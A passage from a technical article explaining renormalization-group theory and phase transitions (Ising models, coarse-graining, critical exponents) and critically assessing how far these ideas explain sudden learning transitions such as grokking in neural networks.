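# Renormalization-group arguments for phase transitions in neural-network learning, and how far the analogy to physical criticality holds

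## Critical points, the renormalization group and sudden changes in training

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system at a specific value of some external condition, as when water boils or a heated iron bar loses its magnetism. The renormalization group (RG) is a method from physics for describing such a system at increasingly coarse scales. It explains why materials as different as water and a magnet show the same quantitative behavior near certain transitions. Over the past decade or so, researchers have applied both ideas to artificial neural networks, which often barely improve for a long time during training and then improve quickly.

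A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors on a set of examples. A *learning transition* is a change in the network's behaviour or internal representation that is quick compared with the training before and after it, whether or not it is a phase transition as physicists define it. A *plateau* is a long stretch of training in which the measured loss or accuracy hardly changes.

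### A network that learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113). They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero.

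By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), the network had fitted its training sums. Its loss on unseen sums stayed high and nearly flat for another 8,000 epochs. Between about epoch 9,400 and epoch 14,000, this loss fell sharply and the network came to answer almost every unseen sum correctly. The set-up, including the data, learning rate and weight decay, stayed the same throughout.

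In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early and begins to generalize only much later, and then quickly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, whose best-known example is division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on held-out cases took close to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the grokking delay as the time at which test accuracy first reaches a chosen level divided by the time at which training accuracy does, which makes it about a thousand in the division run. The delay can be much smaller. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) report a ratio of 33 for a run on addition modulo 97, which reached full training accuracy at step 1,000 and 99% test accuracy at step 33,000.

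The plateau is flat only in the quantities people usually plot. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the trained network and found that it represents the numbers as angles on circles, at five frequencies, and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. They then kept only those five frequencies in the output at earlier stages of training and measured the loss again. This "restricted" loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. When they instead removed only the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, they found that the network relied on them more and more throughout the plateau.

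*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats grokking as the setting where this technique has been demonstrated most completely. It also points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures explain the jump without forecasting it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they lack "a general notion of criticality" from which to predict when the change will come. A theory of critical points, if one applied, would fill that gap by giving the threshold, the behaviour close to it, and a reason to expect the same behaviour in other networks.

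### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn on one toy magnet, the Ising model. It is a lattice of spins, each of them a tiny magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours that agree have lower energy than neighbours that disagree. The probability of any configuration is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \sigma_i \sigma_j\Big), \qquad K = \frac{J}{kT},$$

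where $\sigma_i$ is the value of spin $i$, $J$ the strength of the interaction, $T$ the temperature and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. A large $K$ means a cold magnet and a small $K$ a hot one.

Temperature is the *control parameter* here, the quantity an experimenter varies to cross the transition. The *order parameter* distinguishes the phases and is typically zero in one of them. For the magnet it is the magnetization, the average of all the spins. In a hot magnet the up and down spins cancel, while in a cold one a majority point the same way even without an outside field.

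The same magnet shows both main kinds of phase transition, as *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains. At a low temperature, sweeping a magnetic field from slightly negative to slightly positive makes the magnetization jump from one sign to the other. This is a *first-order* transition. If the magnet is instead cooled from a high temperature with the field at zero, the magnetization starts to grow from zero at the critical temperature $T_c$, without a jump. This transition is *continuous*, and the point where it happens is a *critical point*. Water also has a critical point. The difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks as temperature and pressure rise, and reaches zero there.

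Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines the distinction using the free energy, which is, up to a factor, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials above over all configurations. At a first-order transition, the free energy per spin is continuous but has a kink, so its first derivative does not exist there. At a second-order transition, the usual kind of continuous transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not.

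Both definitions imply that no finite Ising model has a phase transition at any temperature. For any finite number of spins, the sum has finitely many terms, each smooth and positive, so its logarithm is also smooth. A singularity can arise only in the limit of infinitely many spins. Physicists took a while to accept this. Kadanoff retells how a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals could not agree whether the standard formula could produce a sharp transition, and how the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

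Water appears to freeze abruptly because a bucket holds some $10^{25}$ molecules, which makes the change too steep to distinguish from a jump. In small systems the change is visibly gradual. As the number of spins grows, the magnetization of a cold magnet swings from negative to positive over a narrower range of field. *Susceptibility*, the response of the magnetization to a small field, has a smooth and finite peak near $T_c$ in every finite magnet, and *Theories of Matter* (2010) sketches how that peak rises without limit as the magnet gets larger. The rule by which a transition sharpens with size is called *finite-size scaling*. A fast change that stops sharpening as the system grows is a *crossover*. A single steep curve therefore can't show whether a magnet or a network has a phase transition or a crossover, but experimenters can test whether the change keeps sharpening in networks of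 increasing size.

Continuous transitions differ from first-order ones in their *correlation length* $\xi$, the typical distance over which parts of a system fluctuate together. In the Ising model, the correlation between two spins at distance $r$ falls off roughly as $e^{-r/\xi}$, and $\xi$ becomes infinite at the critical point. At a first-order transition, $\xi$ generally stays finite. The growth of $\xi$ is visible in a clear fluid, which turns milky near its critical point because patches of higher and lower density have grown large enough to scatter light.

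Three *critical exponents* describe what happens on the way there:

$$m \sim (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \chi \sim |T - T_c|^{-\gamma}, \qquad \xi \sim |T - T_c|^{-\nu}.$$

Here $m$ is the order parameter and $\chi$ is the susceptibility. Van der Waals's 1873 theory, the first successful theory of liquids and gases, implies $\beta = 1/2$. Thomas Andrews's 1869 measurements on carbon dioxide fit a value much closer to $1/3$. According to *Theories of Matter*, few scientists dwelt on the mismatch because no theory gave any other value. It remained unexplained until the renormalization group was developed.

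### Coarse-graining a chain of spins

*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description by one with fewer variables. The simplest case is a line of Ising spins, and *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) credits the calculation to Michael Nauenberg. Take three neighbours $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \sigma_3$ and add the weight for the middle one pointing up to the weight for it pointing down:

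$$e^{K(\sigma_1 + \sigma_3)} + e^{-K(\sigma_1 + \sigma_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(\sigma_1 + \sigma_3)\big).$$

The result depends only on whether the outer spins agree. If they do, it equals $2\cosh 2K$; if they do not, it equals 2. A direct coupling $K'$ between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$, with a constant in front, reproduces both values provided that $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. In a tidier form,

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

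Doing this to every second spin gives another Ising chain, with half as many spins, twice the spacing and a new coupling. This is one RG step, and it can be repeated because the new model has the same form as the old one.

Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling goes to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. It shrinks because $\tanh K$ is less than 1 for every finite $K$, so squaring it makes it smaller. Every chain above absolute zero therefore flows to $K = 0$, where the spins are independent, and looks disordered at large enough scales.

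In the chain, the correlation between spins at distance $r$ is $(\tanh K)^r$, so squaring $\tanh K$ halves the correlation length $\xi$ in lattice spacings. The physical correlation length stays the same, but the spacing has doubled. An infinite $\xi$ would be unchanged by this halving, but $\xi$ is finite at every positive temperature. The one-dimensional Ising model therefore has no phase transition, as confirmed by its exact free energy, which is smooth at all positive temperatures. Kadanoff explains that heat will always break the line of aligned spins somewhere, and the chain has no other path through which to keep its two ends aligned.

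### The plane, where a fixed point appears

On a square lattice, more than one route connects any two spins, and the flow is qualitatively different. The exact calculation also becomes unmanageable, so some approximation is necessary. Hohm shows that summing over half the spins of the square-lattice model produces couplings between more distant neighbours and among four spins, and further steps would presumably add more.

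The one that Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff devised works as follows. Drop the spin at the centre of each new, larger square, and make up for the lost connections by merging parallel bonds in pairs, which doubles the coupling from $K$ to $2K$. The spins left in the middle of the new bonds then have only two neighbours each, so the chain calculation applies with $2K$ in place of $K$:

$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\cosh 4K.$$

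This map has a *fixed point* at $K^* \approx 0.305$, a value that a step leaves unchanged. Each step moves nearby couplings further from it. If $K$ starts at 0.30, eight steps reduce it to about 0.10, and further steps take it towards complete disorder. If it starts at 0.31, eight steps raise it to about 0.75, and further steps take it towards perfect order. Two magnets that are nearly identical at the scale of single spins therefore differ clearly at 256 times that scale. The fixed point is the critical point, the only finite coupling that a step leaves unchanged and at which the correlation length can be infinite.

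The slope of the map at the fixed point gives an exponent. Ueda (2024), in *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations*, works it out: near $K^*$, each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 1.68. Suppose that a magnet starts at a tiny distance $\delta$ from criticality. It takes $n$ steps for that distance to become of order one, where $1.68^n \approx 1/\delta$. By then the correlation length has shrunk to a few lattice spacings, and since every step halved it, it must have been about $2^n$ to begin with. Eliminating $n$ gives

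$$\xi \sim \delta^{-\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.68} \approx 1.34.$$

Physicists usually write the growth factor as $b^{y_t}$, where $b$ is the change of scale in one step. Here $b = 2$, so $y_t \approx 0.75$, and $\nu = 1/y_t$.

The exact solution of the two-dimensional model has its critical point at $K = 0.441$, with $\nu = 1$, so the approximation finds the transition but gets its numbers only roughly right. *Critical properties of Ising model on Sierpinski fractals* describes the Migdal-Kadanoff method as exact in one dimension but lacking in predictive power above it. Hohm instead keeps two couplings and drops the rest. This puts the critical point at $K = 1/3$, a little closer to the exact value, but the growth factor of 1.72 for a change of scale of $\sqrt{2}$ implies $\nu \approx 0.64$. The two approximations therefore differ by a factor of two in the exponent. An exponent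 estimated from a coarse-grained neural network with only a few couplings kept could be just as unreliable, and there is no exact solution to check it against.

### Relevant directions and universality

A small change to a model is *relevant* if it grows under repeated RG steps, *irrelevant* if it shrinks, and *marginal* if it does neither. In the Migdal-Kadanoff map, the distance $K - K^*$ is relevant because each step multiplies it by about 1.68 when it is small, so a magnet reaches its critical point only if someone tunes the temperature.

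Hohm's calculation has an irrelevant direction, which is not possible with a single coupling. It includes one coupling between nearest neighbours and another between diagonal neighbours. Near the fixed point, each step multiplies one mixture of the two by 1.72 and another by −0.39. After six steps, less than half a percent of the second mixture remains.

Universality follows from this. Two magnets with different amounts of diagonal coupling have different critical temperatures, since each needs its own tuning to cancel the growing mixture. Once tuned, both flow into the same fixed point, because their other differences die away. The exponents come from the slopes at the fixed point, so the two magnets share them. Systems that share exponents for this reason form a *universality class*. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, say that the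 class depends largely on the system's dimension and on the symmetry that matters at the critical point. Chemistry does not affect the class, so the liquid-vapour critical point of water has the same exponents as a three-dimensional magnet.

For ordinary magnets two relevant directions matter, temperature and magnetic field, with growth exponents $y_t$ and $y_h$. In $d$ dimensions these two fix the rest:

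$$\nu = 1/y_t, \qquad \gamma = (2y_h - d)\,\nu, \qquad \beta = (d - y_h)\,\nu.$$

The exact values for the planar Ising model are $y_t = 1$ and $y_h = 15/8$, which give $\beta = 1/8$ and $\gamma = 7/4$. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out to estimate the same two exponents for grokking.

### When everything interacts with everything

One more magnet matters for networks, and it has no geometry at all. In the Curie-Weiss model every spin interacts equally with every other, with a strength that shrinks as $1/N$ so that the total energy stays proportional to the number of spins $N$. Each spin then responds only to the average of all the others. In a large system that average hardly fluctuates, so one may replace it by a fixed number $m$ and ask for consistency. In units where the critical temperature is 1, this gives

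$$m = \tanh(m/T).$$

Above $T = 1$ the only solution is $m = 0$. Just below $T = 1$, two more solutions appear at $m \approx \pm\sqrt{3(1 - T)}$. The square root means $\beta = 1/2$, which is the van der Waals value. Adding a small field to the same equation gives $\gamma = 1$.

A description of this kind, in which each part responds to the average of the rest, is called a *mean-field* theory. It becomes exact for the Curie-Weiss model as $N$ grows. For a magnet with short-range forces it is an approximation, and a poor one near the critical point. A spin on a square lattice has only four neighbours, and near $T_c$ their average fluctuates widely, along with the spins in large regions around them. In one dimension, mean-field theory even predicts an ordered phase that does not exist.

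| Model | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar Ising model, exact | 1/8 | 7/4 | 1 |
| Planar Ising model, Migdal-Kadanoff | – | – | 1.34 |
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last entry in the table comes from mean-field theories of fluids, where distance still has a meaning. In the Curie-Weiss model, all spins are equally far apart, so a correlation length is not defined. Many neural networks are similar, since each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so mean-field exponents are the natural guess for them. A measured $\beta$ of one half would be weak evidence of anything deeper, because almost any smooth theory in which a symmetric order parameter grows from zero produces that exponent.

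### What an analogy has to supply

The magnet has several features that a neural network does not obviously have. Calling a learning transition a critical phenomenon in the full RG sense requires identifying a counterpart for each.

1. A size that can grow. Without it there is no singularity to speak of. The width of the network could serve, or the number of training examples, or the modulus in the addition task. Training time could not: a longer run is still a run of the same finite system.

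2. An order parameter, which ought to vanish in one phase. Test accuracy is the obvious candidate and a treacherous one. Manir and Rupa describe their plateau, at 19.9%, as near chance, but with 97 possible answers chance is about 1%. The probable explanation is that their network sums the internal codes of its two inputs, and so cannot tell $a + b$ from $b + a$. They trained it on a fifth of all pairs, and memorizing those also yields the right answer for their mirror images, about a fifth of the unseen pairs. The plateau thus contains some correct answers that have nothing to do with the later transition.

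3. A control parameter. A physicist sets the temperature, waits for equilibrium and then measures. In the addition run every setting stayed fixed and the change came with time, which is a different kind of event. Weight decay and the amount of data are closer matches. Manir and Rupa call weight decay the dominant control parameter, with grokking only in a narrow range of it. Power and colleagues varied the data in a task on permutations of five objects, and found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, each further percentage point they removed added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. They describe the increase as exponential. Near a critical point one would expect a power law instead, with the time diverging at a definite threshold.

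4. An ensemble, meaning a probability distribution over states, since every quantity in the theory of the magnet is an average over one. For networks it could come from random starting weights, random choices of training data or noise in the training itself. The choice has consequences. When Manir and Rupa trained their two-layer network from five random starts, four runs grokked after delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not done so by step 400,000. A single training curve is one draw from a very broad distribution.

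5. A notion of distance, so that a correlation length has a meaning and it is clear which variables to merge. Neurons within a fully connected layer have no built-in neighbours. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* has to construct an order for them, from the strength of their couplings, before any merging can start.

6. A coarse-graining map that returns a model of the same form as the one it started from, so that one can apply it again and look for fixed points. Redman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Universality of Winning Tickets*, list the formal conditions on the rule that assigns coarse variables to fine ones: its values may not be negative, they must sum to one over the coarse states, and it must respect the symmetry of the system. Their own candidate is the repeated removal of a network's smallest weights, with the activations of the units in the place of spins and the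 loss in the place of energy.

7. Exponents that agree across systems. A power law fitted to one network is a description of that network. Universality would mean that networks with different architectures, or tasks with different details, give the same exponents within their errors, and that a change in something relevant, such as a symmetry of the task, gives different ones.

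## Coarse-graining: what could play the part of a renormalization step in a network

Several things in a network could take the place of a magnet's spins as what is summed over or discarded, and the choice differs among papers that use the term "RG".

| What serves as the scale | One step of the map | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in a trained network | Pass from one layer to the next | After training |
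| Depth in a random network | Update the statistics of a layer's signals | Before training |
| Resolution of the data | Ignore parameter differences that the data cannot detect | As examples accumulate |
| Training time | Discard information about the input | Late in training |
| Number of weights left | Remove the smallest weights and retrain | Between training runs |

Researchers have also merged neurons in order of coupling strength, coarse-grained the spectra of weight matrices, and used mutual information to choose coarse variables.

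### Depth as scale

Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to small local patterns and later layers to larger, more abstract features, much as repeated RG steps replace spins with blocks and then blocks with larger blocks. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) formalized this resemblance.

They worked with the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer network that learns a probability distribution from unlabelled examples. Its visible units $v$ hold the data, such as the spins of a lattice. The data do not specify the values of its hidden units $h$. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. A joint configuration has probability proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$, where the energy $E$ depends on the connection weights. Training adjusts these weights until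 the distribution of the visible units resembles that of the data. Stacking RBMs produces a deep network, in which the hidden units of the first RBM supply the data for the second.

On the physics side they took a scheme of Kadanoff's, variational RG. It couples the original spins $v$, with energy $H(v)$, to a smaller set of coarse spins $h$ through an adjustable function $T(v,h)$, and then sums over the original spins:

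$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h) - H(v)}.$$

Here $H'$ is the energy of the coarse system. One adjusts $T$ to bring the free energy of the coarse system as close as possible to that of the original. In an exact transformation, $T$ satisfies the *trace condition*,

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } v.$$

The mapping consists of one definition, $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$. Substituting it into the first equation turns the right-hand side into $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$, which is the RBM's distribution over its hidden units, apart from a constant. The coarse-grained magnet and the hidden layer therefore have the same energy function.

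This is correct, but it reveals little about learning. The equality holds for any weights, including random ones, because Mehta and Schwab define $T$ to make it true. They note that it does not depend on the form of $E$ and covers every Boltzmann machine. Training enters only through the trace condition. With the same substitution, that condition becomes $\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)} = e^{-H(v)}$, which means that the RBM reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly, so an "exact RG transformation" in this sense is a perfect fit. It does not require the hidden units to describe the large-scale features of the visible ones, or $H'$ to have the same form as $H$, and without the same form one cannot look for fixed points. The two procedures also differ when the fit is imperfect, as it nearly always is, because variational RG minimizes a difference in free energy, while RBM training minimizes the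 mismatch between two distributions.

Mehta and Schwab gave two examples. For the one-dimensional Ising chain, they constructed a deep network by hand, without training, using the successive couplings of the decimation as its weights. They point out that the hidden layers contain no information about half of the visible spins.

In the second example, they trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 20,000 samples (their appendix gives 40,000) of a 40 × 40 Ising lattice. They generated the samples at $K = 0.408$, slightly hotter than the critical point. After training, each hidden unit coupled mainly to a compact patch of the layer below. The patches were similar in size within a layer and grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's block spins. The network could use the 25 top units to roughly reconstruct the large-scale pattern of an individual sample.

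Part of this structure came from the set-up, because Mehta and Schwab added a penalty that pushes weights to zero and chose its strength so that units could not connect to every unit in the layer below. The patches are compact because nearby spins in the Ising data are the most strongly correlated, which makes neighbouring spins the best inputs for a unit limited to a few. A good compression method with sparse connections might find such blocks whether or not its layers follow an RG flow.

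### The dispute over the trace condition

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attacked the mapping with a counterexample. Take a system $x$ with energy $H(x)$ and add a coarse system $x'$ so that the joint energy is

$$H(x) + K(x) + H(x') + \ln \tilde Z, \qquad \tilde Z = \sum_x e^{-H(x)-K(x)},$$

where $K(x)$ is any function that is not constant. Summing $e^{-\text{energy}}$ over both systems gives the same total as for $x$ alone, so the free energy is exactly right. Yet the model's distribution for $x$ is now proportional to $e^{-H(x)-K(x)}$, which is wrong, and $K$ can make it as wrong as one likes. The construction also survives an external field: all derivatives of the free energy with respect to the field can agree as well. A scheme can therefore get the magnetization right and still fail to learn the data.

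Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Kadanoff and colleagues had warned in 1976 that a good free energy does not guarantee good derivatives. The mapping relies on the trace condition, which is stronger than equality of free energies, and a non-constant $K$ violates the trace condition. Schwab and Mehta also admitted that a misprint in their 2014 paper may have caused the confusion. The paper linked the two conditions with "if and only if", but the trace condition implies equality of free energies and the converse does not hold.

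In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues answered that the trace condition is too weak to define renormalization. Any two systems that do not interact satisfy it, so a cat in a heat bath would count as a renormalized dog if the two animals did not interact. In the notation above, if $T$ depends only on $h$ and $e^{T}$ sums to one, the condition holds for every $v$, but the "coarse" spins carry no information about the original ones.

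*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) reaches a similar result. It multiplies the separate distributions of the visible and hidden units to get a joint distribution in which the two layers are independent. This distribution satisfies the equations that Mehta and Schwab used to identify an RBM with an RG step, although it is clearly neither. *Towards quantifying information flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) makes the more general point that the structural analogy holds for any hierarchical Bayesian model.

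Schwab and Mehta were right that the original counterexample did not apply to their definition, but the definition does allow transformations that do no coarse-graining, as their critics argued.

Lin and colleagues also argued that the missing ingredient is a decision about which features matter. They considered a random image whose energy is a sum of squared terms, integrated over the image: the brightness itself with coefficient $y_0$, its first derivative with $y_1$, its second derivative with $y_2$, and so on. Higher derivatives pick up finer detail. Replacing each block of $b \times b$ pixels with a suitably scaled average preserves the form of the energy and changes each coefficient $y_i$ to $b^{2-2i}y_i$. With $b = 2$, $y_0$ grows fourfold, $y_1$ stays the same and $y_2$ shrinks to a quarter. Fine detail is irrelevant here because a physicist chose to average over it. Someone interested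 in the image's texture would choose a different map. An RBM receives raw data with no such instruction, so Lin and colleagues regard RG as a special case of supervised learning, in which the labels specify what to keep.

They allow one exception, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), a numerical method for quantum systems. It fits a layered family of wave functions to a given quantum state without using labels, and the result does describe an RG flow. Physicists have converted it into a learning algorithm that assumes local correlations fully characterize the data and computes probabilities directly instead of sampling them. But a generic network lacks the coarse-graining structure that MERA's designers built into its layers.

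### Measuring the flow of a trained machine

The argument over definitions does not settle what trained networks do. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018), Iso, Shiba and Yokoo noted that Mehta and Schwab had shown local blocks but had not shown that the learned weights generate an RG flow. They tried to measure the flow directly.

They trained RBMs on 25,000 configurations of a 10 × 10 Ising lattice, 1,000 at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, in units where the critical temperature is 2.27. They then passed new configurations from the visible layer to the hidden layer and back, up to 1,000 times. To estimate the temperature of the resulting configurations, they used a second network that they had trained on configurations labelled by temperature. A single configuration of such a small lattice gives a poor estimate, so they tracked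 the distribution of estimates over many configurations.

With 64 hidden units, the readings moved to the critical temperature from both above and below. They peaked there within several passes when started from $T = 0$ and within about 50 when started from $T = 6$. Configurations that started near the critical temperature stayed there. An RG flow, by contrast, leads away from that temperature. Each pass also returns a lattice with as many spins as before, so it does not coarsen the lattice in the ordinary sense.

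The attraction to the critical temperature is striking because nothing in the training marked that temperature as special. Iso and colleagues left the two temperatures nearest to it out of the training set and got the same result. Extending the range of training temperatures to 10 and adding infinite temperature also made little difference. They conjecture that critical configurations contain clusters of all sizes, so they have the features of every temperature at once and remain stable when the RBM adds the features it has learned.

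But where the flow ends depends on the RBM's number of hidden units and its training data, whereas the magnet's fixed point depends on the interaction between its spins. RBMs with no more hidden than visible units all flowed to the critical temperature, and those with fewer hidden units got there faster. With 225 hidden units, the measured temperature reached the critical value after about ten passes and then drifted higher, which Iso and colleagues attribute to the larger RBM having learned a lot of noise. An RBM trained only on temperatures from 4 to 6 flowed towards the high-temperature end, and one trained only on $T = 0$ flowed to the low-temperature end.

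De Mello Koch and colleagues checked whether the endpoint is a critical magnet. They trained an RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on 1.2 million configurations at 60 temperatures. After 26 passes, the magnetization near the critical temperature followed a power law with exponent 0.126, close to the exact value $\beta = 1/8$. The fit is weak evidence on its own because it has two free parameters and uses only three temperatures, one of which is above the critical point, where a large magnet has no magnetization.

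Correlations in space are a harder test. At criticality, the correlation between two spins at distance $r$ falls off as $r^{-2\Delta}$ with $\Delta = 1/8$. The RBM's configurations gave a value slightly below 1/8 at $T = 2.2$ and slightly above it at $T = 2.3$, as expected. De Mello Koch and colleagues then tested a local energy, the product of a spin with the sum of its four neighbours, for which theory gives $\Delta = 1$. Its correlation falls off much faster and so probes shorter distances. Ordinary simulations on a lattice of the same size gave $1.02 \pm 0.04$, so the lattice was large enough to recover the exponent, but the RBM gave no stable value at any of the three temperatures they tried.

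They conclude that the RBM reproduces the largest structures of the critical magnet but differs from it at smaller scales. In the notation used for magnets, the two values of $\Delta$ are $d - y_h$ and $d - y_t$, so the RBM got the magnetic-field exponent $y_h$ right but missed the temperature exponent $y_t$, which determines $\nu$.

These experiments iterate a single RBM. De Mello Koch and colleagues also tested the original proposal, that each layer of a stack performs one RG step. They trained a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units on 30,000 critical lattices and correlated each hidden unit with every visible spin. The stack produced patches of strong correlation similar to those from block averaging, which gives one patch per coarse spin. Correlations within the patches fell off with distance at about the same rate as for RG, but with an offset that they could not explain. On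 a larger lattice, some hidden units correlated with several separate patches, which never happens with block averaging.

The temperature readings agreed less well. Three rounds of block averaging on a 64 × 64 lattice gave readings of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. In a stack of three RBMs, with inputs at $T = 2$ or at the critical temperature, the first layer's readings peaked near the critical temperature, the second layer's were much higher, and the third layer's were the same as the second's. With an input at $T = 2.7$, the reading fell from the second layer to the third. De Mello Koch and colleagues say that this calls into question whether layers correspond to RG steps.

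The mismatch may be worse than they suggest. They expect the temperature to double at each step, but near the fixed point the distance from the critical temperature doubles instead. A lattice at $T = 2$ starts on the ordered side, so RG should make it colder.

### A critical point before training

Depth gives a cleaner flow in a network that has learned nothing yet. Consider a wide network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit, and leave out constant offsets. On average half of the squared signal survives the rectification, so each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by $c/2$. After $\ell$ layers it has changed by

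$$(c/2)^{\ell} = e^{\pm \ell/\xi}, \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{|\ln (c/2)|}.$$

At $c = 1.8$ about half a percent of the mean square remains after 50 layers, and at $c = 2.2$ it has grown more than a hundredfold. At $c = 2$ it stays constant, and the depth scale $\xi$ is infinite. Other activation functions need a different critical variance, and in general one must also track how the similarity between two inputs changes with depth. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin have developed the theory of such flows for networks of large but finite width, and use it to choose *critical initializations*, starting weights for which signals neither explode nor fade.

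This flow has more of the magnet's features than the trained RBMs do. It has a control parameter, a repeatable map, and a length that diverges at a threshold. According to Erdmenger and colleagues, the critical point appears to control how deep a network can be and still train, because information about the input can travel through any number of layers only at that point. But $\xi$ is a number of layers, not a distance between neurons. Near the threshold it grows as $2/|c-2|$. The exponent of 1 comes from expanding a logarithm, so finding the same exponent in many architectures would not be evidence that they share a universality class in the magnet's sense.

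Erdmenger and colleagues looked for a common measure of the two kinds of flow. They used the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For the Ising models, $p$ was the original distribution and $q$ the distribution after successive decimation steps. For random feedforward networks, $p$ described the input layer and $q$ a deeper layer. Both curves rose steadily and levelled off at a height that depended on the couplings in the Ising models and on the weight statistics in the networks.

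They called the behaviour qualitatively identical, but the same shape of curve appears in the one-dimensional chain, which has no phase transition. For the chain, their formula gives a final height of $K \tanh K - \ln\cosh K$ per spin, or 0.33 at $K = 1$. This is the amount by which the chain's entropy falls short of that of independent spins, and it varies smoothly with $K$. In the two-dimensional model, they varied the coupling through its critical value and saw no change in the curve. The random networks also have a critical point, and the relative entropy showed no sign of it either. The shared curve shows that both procedures lose information steadily, which is true of many procedures.

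### Using scale to interpret networks

If a network sorted its features by scale, it would be easier to understand. Greenspan and colleagues have proposed a related AI-safety agenda, called scale-aware interpretability, that looks to renormalization for ways to relate fine and coarse descriptions of a network. Forum critics object that attention mixes scales and that RG cannot be run backwards.

In a transformer, attention lets each position in a text draw on any other, near or far. A single layer can therefore combine neighbouring words and words a thousand places apart, which no block-spin step does. This is a strong objection to treating a layer as a renormalization step if scale means distance in the text. A defender could use scale to mean something else, such as the level of abstraction, but would then have to define it and say which variables to merge. De Mello Koch and colleagues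 face the same problem when they look beyond magnets, because it may be unclear what counts as local in general data.

The other objection is that coarse-graining loses information, because many configurations of fine spins lead to the same coarse one. Erdmenger and colleagues point out that one can compute the average of a coarse quantity from either description, but the average of a fine-grained quantity only from the fine one. A coarse account of a network could thus predict its overall behaviour without identifying the weights responsible. That would be a serious limitation for editing a particular mechanism, but less of one for monitoring what the network is doing.

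### Which maps could explain a change during training

None of the experiments on RBMs followed a flow through a learning transition. Erdmenger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that RG along the layers explains learning at all. An RG step has to preserve the sum over all configurations, so the old couplings determine the new ones, whereas in training the couplings change in response to data.

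That objection rules out treating a training step as an RG step, but training could still carry a network's weights across a boundary between two kinds of flow through its layers. Changing a magnet's temperature is likewise not an RG step, but a small change near the critical point matters so much because the RG flow leads to different endpoints on either side. To test whether training does something similar, one would compute the flow through the layers at many moments during training and check whether its endpoint switches when the test loss falls. The boundary would also need an unstable fixed point, which pushes nearby starting points apart, whereas the critical temperature in the smaller RBMs of Iso and colleagues is a stable one.

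Critical initialization can explain why a deep network trains from one choice of starting weights and not from another, but it cannot by itself explain why the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues stayed on its plateau until about epoch 9,400, since the starting weights were the same throughout the run. The calculation assumes independent random weights, so it no longer applies without modification once training has correlated the weights with the data and with one another.

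Pruning could serve as a renormalization step that acts on trained weights. Redman and colleagues study *winning tickets*, which are sparse parts of a network that do about as well as the whole when trained on their own from their original starting weights. Winning tickets found on one task often work on related tasks, and Redman and colleagues treat this as a form of universality, with repeated pruning as the renormalization flow. The scale in their account is the fraction of weights that remain, and each step includes a new round of training. The account might therefore explain a sudden loss of accuracy at some level of sparsity, but it doesn't cover a jump within a single training run, where no weights are removed.

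Two further proposals treat learning itself as the RG flow. According to the first, a two-phase account of training, a network fits its examples and later compresses its representation of them, and this compression resembles RG. The late compression is consistent with the delayed generalization seen in grokking. The analogy is loose because losing information is only one part of an RG step. The account would also need a rule that maps the network at one stage of training to a network of the same form at the next, and a reason for compression to speed up at a particular moment.

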